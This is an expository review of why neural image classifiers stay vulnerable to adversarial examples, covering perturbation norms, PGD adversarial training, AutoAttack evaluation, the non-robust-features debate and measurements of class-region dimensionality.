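# Why adversarial vulnerability of neural networks is hard to eliminate: training data, inductive bias and how far robustness generalises

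## Adversarial examples, the standard defence and the argument to be tested

Adversarial examples are inputs deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets them wrong, even though their correct label is unchanged. The best-known examples are photographs given to an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The classifier may label a photo correctly, then give a different answer with high confidence after changes to the pixels that a person cannot see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues documented this in deep networks in 2013. They also found that networks with different designs or training images often misclassify the same altered picture. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) treats this transfer between networks as a sign that the weakness is a systematic property of deep learning rather than a fault in one implementation.

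Researchers have proposed defences for more than a decade, and others have broken most of them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews this history. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Tramèr and colleagues then broke thirteen more, published between 2018 and 2020. One method, adversarial training, has held up under repeated attack, but it gives only partial protection. A possible explanation is that a defence works by adding examples or assumptions chosen by its designers to training, so its benefit doesn't extend far beyond them.

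### Definitions, norms and datasets

Researchers usually state the problem as a game in which a rule limits what the attacker may change. Write x for an image, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, y for its correct label, and δ for the list of changes the attacker adds to x. The perturbation set, Δ, contains every δ that the rule allows. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) calls δ a successful adversarial perturbation if it belongs to Δ and the classifier's top answer for x + δ differs from y. The designers of a test choose Δ so that y remains the correct label for every altered image.

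Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every alteration in Δ. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because Δ includes leaving the image unchanged.

Most studies limit the size of δ with a norm, a measure of length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. These norms can rank the same alterations differently, so a limit in one can permit an alteration that a limit in another forbids. Shifting all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03, an ℓ2 norm of 1.7 and an ℓ1 norm of 96. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in all three norms.

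Three collections of labelled images recur in this field:

- MNIST consists of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour photos in ten classes such as cat, truck and frog, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 inputs.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, consists of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take them in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 inputs.

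The usual perturbation limits are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so a limit of 8/255 lets each value change by at most eight levels.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) dispute these rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They count as adversarial any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles some original. They note that real attackers seldom need invisible changes. Someone streaming a pirated pay-per-view boxing match can get it past an automatic copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers will tolerate the result. They argue that defences against tiny perturbations mostly address toy problems that match no specific security concern. Croce and colleagues concede part of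 this when they call robustness to small norm-limited changes necessary but not sufficient. The small-change rule is still useful for studying causes because it leaves no doubt about the correct label, so any failure under it is clearly the network's mistake.

### How invisible changes add up

Even a linear classifier, a far simpler model than a neural network, shows the effect. One built for CIFAR-10 images might multiply each of the 3,072 input values by a weight, add up the products to get a score, and label the image "cat" if the score is above zero. If every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01 and an attacker may change each value by at most 8/255 (about 0.031), the attacker can reduce the score by lowering the values that have positive weights and raising those that have negative ones. Each change reduces the score by about 0.0003, so all 3,072 together reduce it by about 0.96. An image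 that scored +0.5 then scores −0.46 and is no longer labelled "cat".

If the direction of each change is instead chosen by a coin flip, most of the changes cancel out. The score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.02, so the image that scored +0.5 is still classified as a cat.

This reasoning comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). An aligned perturbation moves the score by εmn, where ε is the most each input can change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Its effect therefore grows in proportion to n, while its ℓ∞ norm stays at ε. The effect of random noise grows only with the square root of n, so an aligned perturbation moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise for a CIFAR-10 image, and nearly 390 times as far for an ImageNet image.

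A neural network has no single list of weights for an attacker to align changes with, but the attacker can use the gradient instead. Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is wrong. For each input value, the gradient gives the direction in which a slight change would raise the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues moved every value by ε in that direction, a one-step attack they called the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with ε at 0.25, it caused one type of network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. Training on examples the attack produced lowered the error rate to 17.9%. The linear example predicts this pattern, since random noise almost never contains the damaging direction.

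The linear account assumes that a deep network behaves as a linear function near an image. The measurements in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contradict this. Images and their fast-gradient counterparts lay in different linear pieces of the function, and the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Many small aligned changes can still add up to a large one, but the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear looks doubtful.

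### Adversarial training

The defence in its standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has altered each image in the worst permitted way:

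$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\ \right]$$

The inner maximum over δ is the attack, and the outer part is the training. If the whole expression were close to zero, almost no permitted alteration would cause an error, whatever method the attacker used to look for one.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack in smaller steps. For CIFAR-10 they took seven steps of size 2 and limited the total change in each colour value to 8 on the 0–255 scale. One round might go as follows for a colour value that is 100 in the original photo.

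1. The attack starts from a random point inside the permitted range, which for this value runs from 92 to 108. Say it starts at 105.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to all 3,072 values of the altered image.
3. It looks only at the sign of each gradient. If a higher value would raise the loss, it adds 2, and the 105 becomes 107. Otherwise it subtracts 2.
4. It moves any value that has left its range back to the nearest edge. A second step upwards would give 109, which becomes 108. This is the projection that the method's name refers to.
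5. After seven such steps the training algorithm takes the altered image, keeps the label of the original, and adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss on it.

The next time the same photo comes up, the attack starts over against the updated network, so each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, gives some mathematical support for step 5. It implies that the gradient at the worst-case image can be used to lower the worst-case loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because these networks are not smooth functions and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss fall steadily in practice. They also started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended with very similar losses, which suggests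 that attackers who rely on gradients would not find much higher ones. They acknowledged that isolated points with higher losses might exist.

Training against the one-step attack takes less computation, but with a limit as large as 8, the networks fitted the narrow range of examples that this attack produces and had no robustness against PGD. The CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

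### Scoring a defence with AutoAttack

As those three figures show, measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. True robust accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every alteration in Δ, and computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size. An attack searches Δ for an alteration that causes an error. If it finds one, the network is not robust on that image, but if it finds none, a better attack might still succeed. The share of images still classified correctly after an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Certification methods give lower bounds by proving that no alteration in Δ can change the answer for a given image, but these bounds are often far below the true value.

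A weak attack can make the upper bound almost useless, and plain PGD is sometimes weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced PGD's failures to two main causes. One is the fixed step size, which the tester has to guess. The other is the usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network assigns a probability very near 1 to its answer, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer can cause this by multiplying all the network's outputs by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions.

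Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and leaves no settings for the tester to choose. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's outputs. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients, so vanishing gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the PGD version with cross-entropy left 79.67% of images correctly classified, while the four attacks together left 40.22%.

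Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them, and one MNIST defence fell from a reported 64.25% to 0%. Adversarially trained networks lost much less accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.04% to 44.04%. RobustBench, the public ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and adds the result of any stronger attack that others report. It excludes some designs, such as networks with random components, because these often hinder standard attacks without being much more robust.

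*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple algorithms detect nearly all of its changes and such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This is a fair point about a fixed attack, but an attacker who knows the detector can adapt to it, as Carlini and Wagner did with ten detectors. Gilmer and colleagues observe that such detection works only if the attacker has to act before the defender. A detector also doesn't correct the classifier's error, which is what needs explaining.

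### Inductive bias, dataset bias and added assumptions

A finite set of labelled images never determines how a network should classify all other images, because many functions fit the set equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these functions over the others, including the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the loss.

A dataset bias is a regularity in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. For example, if every cow in a training set stands on grass, the link between cows and grass is a dataset bias. A network could fit these photos using the animal's shape or the green background, and which one it relies on depends on its inductive bias. Adding photos of cows on beaches would weaken the dataset bias, whereas a new architecture or training objective would change the inductive bias.

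Vulnerability to small perturbations could come from the training data, the network's inductive bias, or both. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a large enough network can represent a robust function, so capacity is not the obstacle in principle. But ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function. They wrote that robustness "must be encoded in the training procedure somehow."

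Data augmentation is one way to encode the belief that a particular alteration to an input does not matter. A developer who believes that mirror images of cats are still cats can add mirrored copies of the training photos with the same labels, and the network learns to ignore mirroring. The method goes wrong when the belief is false. Adding mirrored copies of the letter b, for example, would train the network to label a d as a b.

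Adversarial training also turns an assumption into training examples. The assumption is that shifting each colour value by up to eight levels never changes what a picture shows, so each altered image gets the label of its original without anyone checking it. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. Here too the assumption can be false. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier study that allowed changes of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, for which no label is right. Adversarial training differs from ordinary augmentation in that its examples, made with PGD, almost never occur unless someone makes them, whereas mirrored cats appear in real photo collections.

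In the linear case, adding adversarial examples to the training data has the same effect as adding a preference for small weights. An image's margin is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero. The worst permitted perturbation lowers the margin by exactly ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, a reduction of 0.96 in the earlier example. Training on worst-case images is therefore identical to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every margin, which favours classifiers whose weights have a small ℓ1 norm. No such exact formula exists for deep networks, so experiments are needed to find out how the added examples change the learned function.

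### The argument in five premises

The explanation under test can now be set out in full.

1. Ordinary training data contain patterns that help to predict the label but break under small changes (non-robust features), and the data and the learner's inductive bias together lead networks to use them.
2. A defence counters this by adding particular examples or assumptions to training.
3. The robustness gained extends mainly to alterations similar to the ones added.
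4. It costs performance on other data, including unaltered images.
5. More data and larger models have reduced these limits without removing them.

If all five premises hold, vulnerability persists because developers cannot list in advance every alteration that should not matter, and because handling each one they do list has a drawback. The premises do not prove that robust networks are impossible.

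The premises also differ in kind. The premise that defences add examples or assumptions is close to a description of how adversarial training works, while the other four are empirical and could turn out false. The argument depends most on the claim that robustness stays close to what training added. If training against small ℓ∞ changes also protected a network against rotations, stickers and blur, a single well-chosen assumption might be enough, and the conclusion would no longer follow. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* agrees with the argument on both this claim and the loss of accuracy, describing adversarial training as failing to transfer across threat models (the rules about what an attacker may do) and as subject to a persistent trade-off with clean accuracy. The premise about data and scale is the most likely to become outdated. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network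 of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while a network from 2023 has 71.07%.

### Expectations of progress

Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that "secure neural networks are within reach". They called their own CIFAR-10 result "far from satisfactory", but expected larger networks and further work along the same lines to improve it. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped in 2014 that better optimisation methods would eventually make it possible to train less linear, more resistant networks. Others expect the problem to fade as systems become more capable and their internal representations become more like people's.

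FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, doubted this in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI arrives, 45% that they solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never do. It counts the problem as solved once nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, which FAR.AI intends as a low bar. These are subjective guesses, but they still imply a 65% chance of an eventual solution. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, assumes for planning purposes that the problem will persist. It announced a proof that extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presents the result as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

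Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, expect adversarial examples to remain until someone trains networks in which the images confidently assigned to a class vary in about as few independent directions as natural images of that class. They sampled images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence and estimated the number of these directions. It was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for natural photos of one class. They argue that a region this large passes close to almost every image, so a small change is enough to move an image into it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have fewer directions, but the most robust ones still had about 250. The evidence is a correlation backed by a simplified geometric model,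 so it leaves open whether shrinking these regions would itself make a network robust.

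## Patterns in training data that predict labels but break easily

Ordinary training rewards a network only for giving the right label, so it doesn't favour a cat's ears over a faint pattern of pixels if both predict "cat" equally well. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that photo collections contain many such patterns, that networks rely on them, and that attackers succeed by changing them to indicate a different label. On this account, the network errs because it uses evidence that is usually reliable but that people neither see nor use.

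### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Their definitions cover two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. They rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data.

A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

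$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\right]\ \ge\ \rho$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if this still holds after an attacker has changed every image in the way that hurts the feature most:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\ y\cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right]\ \ge\ \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0.

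Suppose a fur score is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the permitted changes can shift it by at most 0.1. Its worst-case average is 0.9, so it is robust. A faint texture score might average 0.5 in the direction of the correct label, while the permitted changes can shift it by 2. Its worst-case average is −1.5, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. Both results depend on Δ, the set of permitted changes, so a feature can be robust under one choice of Δ and non-robust under another.

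Ilyas and colleagues worked out the consequences mathematically for data in which each class follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In a small example, each input has a coarse value, with an average of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 1, and a fine value, with an average of +0.1 or −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The most accurate classifier weights each value by its average divided by its variance, so the coarse value gets a weight of 1 and the fine value 40. It is right 98.7% of the time, but only 9.0% if an attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.2. A classifier that uses only the coarse value is right 84.1% of the time, and 78.8% under the same attack.

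In their theorem, adversarial training acts as if every variance were larger than it is. This matters most where the variance is small, so the fine value loses most of its weight. They describe this as enforcing a prior, which fits the premise that defences add assumptions to training.

### A training set rebuilt from robust features

If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, removing them should make ordinary training produce a more robust network. Nobody can delete such features from photos directly, so Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training set using an adversarially trained network as a filter.

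1. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. They gave it a training image, say of a frog, and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. These are the features that the network bases its answer on.
3. They took another training image at random, say of a truck, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 small steps so that the network's activations came as close as possible to those for the frog.
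4. They labelled the result "frog".

Because the starting image is random, whatever remains of the truck has no systematic connection with the label. The features that the robust network uses are the main link between image and label. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks in the ordinary way on each rebuilt set and tested them on normal CIFAR-10 test images.

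| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, images rebuilt with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

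Ordinary training thus produced a fragile network or a partly robust one depending on the images. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the rebuilt images did not just encode the filter's weights. Vulnerability therefore cannot come from the training algorithm alone. But the robustness originated in adversarial training, which had already taught the filter which patterns survive ℓ2 changes. The experiment does not show how to obtain robustness without first choosing a perturbation set.

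Networks trained on the rebuilt images also kept only part of the robustness, and later tests with other limits found larger losses. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such networks with AutoAttack. Accuracy under attack was 18.93% with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, close to the original 21.85%, but at most 12.37% with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found 2.0% with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. These ℓ∞ tests are harder than the original one because they allow ℓ2 changes of up to 0.87 and 1.74, but that doesn't explain the gap to adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remain in the rebuilt images. Li and colleagues conclude that the model itself is a source of vulnerability alongside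 the data.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets in which only non-robust features were meant to match the labels. They used PGD to alter each training image, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labelled the image with that class. In one version they picked the wrong class at random for each image. In the other they used the next class in the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every dog "frog".

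To a person, both sets look like ordinary photos with wrong labels. Someone who learned from the shifted set would call every cat a deer. Yet new networks trained on these sets gave many unaltered test images their true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, accuracy was 63.3% for random labels and 43.7% for shifted ones. On Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, it was 87.9% and 64.4% respectively. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret, because 118 of the 203 classes in Restricted ImageNet are dogs.

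The shifted version is more striking because the features people use to recognise a cat were present in the images labelled "deer" and predicted that label perfectly during training. A network that had learned those features would also label cats "deer" in the test. The trained network gave the shifted label to only 16.2% of test images and the true label to 43.7%. It must therefore have learned largely from the tiny perturbations, and the patterns it learned from them must also hold for real deer.

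If a perturbation towards "deer" only exploited a quirk of one network, a new network trained on such perturbations would learn that quirk, which would not help it classify normal photos. The training does help, so the perturbations must contain patterns that occur in photos of deer. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to create the shifted set, the effect disappeared. The new network gave the true label to 5.8% of test images and the shifted label to 65.5%, as a person would expect. They also tested the networks from the main experiment on CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of test images. Accuracy was still 55% for random labels and 44% for shifted ones, so overfitting to one much-used test set does not explain the results.

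The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photos would learn similar brittle patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a shifted set made with a ResNet-50 network. When the same architectures were trained normally, ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled those that learned most from the shifted set. This agrees with the prediction, but five architectures provide only modest evidence.

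### Objections in the Distill discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, several with new experiments. The original team answered all six in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019, *Robust Feature Leakage*) tested whether robust features could explain the accuracy on normal images. When labels are random, a robust feature starts out unrelated to them, but PGD can nudge it slightly towards the assigned label in every image, and a new network may pick up this faint but consistent signal. Goh trained a linear classifier using only ten demonstrably robust features. It reached 23.5% on normal CIFAR-10 test images after training on the random-label set, so robust features can account for part of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted set, it reached only 6.81%, below chance. The shifted set therefore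 provides sounder evidence that non-robust features predict labels, although the networks originally trained on it were less accurate.

Wallace (2019, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*) questioned whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it too generalised to the normal test set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the wrong labels contain information. If a moderately accurate network has learned that green backgrounds go with frogs, it will label a horse in a green field "frog", and a new network can learn the link between green and frogs from that error. They consider this the same process as in their own experiment, where one network passes useful features to another. On that reading, networks can learn from seemingly nonsensical labels in general, and perturbations are one way of conveying the information.

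*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful features. Ordinary PGD looks for changes that make one network classify an image as a chosen wrong class, such as "deer". Nakkiran looked for changes that do this while ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still classify the image correctly. A pattern shared by all the networks would fool the ten as well, so the search avoids such patterns. With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, these attacks succeeded on 98.6% of images, about as often as PGD, but they fooled a newly trained network in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

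Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. The new network gave the true label to 2.5% of normal test images and the shifted label to 75.9%, so it had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. With ordinary PGD, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. This confirms that PGD perturbations contain useful patterns, but the network learned more from the images' visible content than from the perturbations, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Which of the two a network learns more from seems to depend on the details of the attack.

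Nakkiran used a toy problem to show how such bugs can arise. The images were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A simple linear classifier can separate the two kinds even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1. A neural network trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of only 0.01 was enough to alter its answer for almost every test image. Nakkiran argues that fitting the wrong labels forces the function to change steeply between similar images. Engstrom and colleagues point out that the problem disappears without label noise or overfitting, so the data still contribute to the vulnerability, though not through any brittle feature.

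Nakkiran also called the formal definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define another function that equals it on all realistic images but takes wild values on inputs very close to those images. This function counts as useful and non-robust, so every dataset contains non-robust features by definition. Engstrom and colleagues, replying to a related construction by Goh, accept that their framework is looser than their experiments. If a non-robust feature were just a robust one mixed with meaningless fragile noise, an attack would reverse only the noise, and a network trained on the shifted set would link the robust feature with the wrong label. It would then do badly on normal images, but the actual network scored 43.7% on them. The argument therefore rests more on that experiment than on the definition.

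Another comment treated the finding as a special case of the known principle that models fail under distribution shift because they rely on superficial regularities in their training data. Adversarial perturbations would then be the worst case of such a shift. The comment noted, for example, that networks can classify photos from fine detail that people cannot see. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should cover much more than small norm-limited changes, and said that finding more families of useful features that people cannot understand would support their thesis. They added that researchers had mostly blamed sensitivity to noise on flaws that better models would remove. If the general principle is right, training against one kind of small change addresses only one family of superficial patterns.

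Engstrom and colleagues also denied claiming, as readers had thought, that adversarial examples can never be bugs or that the dataset is their only cause. They maintained that fixing bugs such as overfitting will not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples, because accurate networks will still have useful but brittle patterns to learn.

### Usefulness outside the original setting

The original experiments used networks trained with labels. Li and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are also useful to three methods that learn from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of the same photo similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove noise. Li and colleagues applied each method to image sets containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then fitted a linear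 classifier to what the network had learned. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal images.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these methods and ordinary supervised training was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134. Adversarial examples also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a particular way of learning.

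This is consistent with the definition of Ilyas and colleagues, which requires only that a feature predict the label. Li and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from a network trained with labels, so a method that doesn't use labels was unlikely to learn them. But the results do narrow the claim, because they show that the brittle patterns are less a property of photos in general than of photos combined with the task of predicting their labels.

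Within that task, the finding holds for other kinds of images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label experiment on five collections of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Accuracy on normal test images was 59.24% for tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.62% for chest X-rays, where chance is 50%. Robust features may have contributed to these figures, since Goh found leakage of such features with random labels. Under distortions such as blur and noise, the accuracy of most networks trained this way fell to just above chance. *Natural Jammers* (2026) extends the account to unaltered images. It identifies a set of normal test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and presents this as evidence that non-robust features can mislead without an attacker.

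Some theoretical work also explains why networks can learn from perturbations. In a linear classifier trained by gradient descent from zero, the weights are a weighted sum of the training images. A perturbation aligned with those weights is therefore a faint blend of the training images, which a new classifier can recover from many such perturbations. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* derives a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the training images are mutually orthogonal. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* removes that assumption with a proof that holds for any data distribution, provided the network is wide. This may slightly weaken the original inference, because if learning from perturbations works for any kind of data, its success with photos is weaker evidence of something peculiar to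 photos.

### Bugs, features and a rival mechanism

Both bugs and useful patterns can produce adversarial examples, and Crawford and colleagues estimated how often attacks use each. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights, then tested the copies on adversarial examples made for the original. They counted an example as manipulating features of the data if it also changed the copies' answers substantially, and as a bug if the copies hardly reacted. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks were bugs when the limit on changes to the image was very small, but most manipulated features when the limit was larger.

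After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary PGD examples kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, while examples constructed not to transfer returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. Adversarial training protected CIFAR-10 networks against bugs at small perturbation limits, and attackers needed changes of about 32/255 to manipulate features to a comparable extent. The defence therefore seems to do more than remove non-robust features. One weakness of the method is that it would count a quirk shared by all copies of an architecture as a feature of the data. Crawford and colleagues regard bugs and features as ends of a continuum.

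Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This rarely matters with normal inputs, because few features are active at once and the network can ignore weak signals. But an attacker can activate many features together, so that their small effects add up. If 100 features each rise by 0.1 and each passes on 5% of its rise to a target feature, the target rises by 0.5.

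Gorton and Lewis tested this in toy networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and generally made the networks more vulnerable, while adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, they could measure superposition only indirectly, by how well a second, simpler network reconstructed the activations. Reconstruction was better for the more robust networks, as the hypothesis predicts. Nobody can yet vary superposition directly in such networks, so whether it causes their vulnerability remains untested.

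Their hypothesis also offers another explanation for why a new network can learn something useful from the mislabelled images. The perturbations would activate interfering combinations of circuits that are useful in themselves. The brittleness would then come from how the network stores its features, and a network trained on the same photos could be more robust if it stored its features differently.

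## What training data leave open and the learner decides

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 possible levels each, so about $10^{7398}$ different images are possible. The training set contains only 50,000 images, but a trained network assigns a label to every possible image. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as a division of the whole input space into labelled regions separated by decision boundaries. An adversarial example lies just across a boundary from an image that the network labels correctly. The training labels constrain these regions only at the training images, so the learner's inductive bias determines the boundaries everywhere else.

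Random testing rarely reveals how close the boundaries are. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, trained a separate network on each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For every image they attacked successfully, they tried 2,000 random changes at each of several sizes, up to ten times the size of the successful attack. On the pair they report in detail, aeroplanes and cats, the network's answer usually stayed the same even under the largest random changes, which made the aeroplane hard for a person to recognise. Training with random noise barely reduced the vulnerability, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST. It also made the networks much less accurate.

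### The images a network confidently assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the input space a network gives to each class. For a class c, they consider all images x, with D values between 0 and 1, to which the network assigns c with a probability above 0.9:

$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^D:\ p(c\mid x)>0.9\,\}$$

They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and use the gradient to raise the probability the network assigns to, say, "cat" step by step, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. They use up to a million such samples to estimate the set's dimension in two ways.

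The participation ratio counts the directions in which the samples vary substantially. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it equals

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, while 3,072 equal variances give 3,072.

The two-nearest-neighbour method estimates a set's dimension from the distances between each sample and its two closest neighbours. In a set of dimension d, the second distance is more than twice the first with probability 2⁻ᵈ, which is one in two on a line and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The method underestimates large dimensions unless the number of samples is extremely large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

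| Network and input size | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 3,072 values | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", 3,072 values | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| Ordinary ImageNet network, 150,528 values | over 130,000 | about 20 | not measured | not measured |
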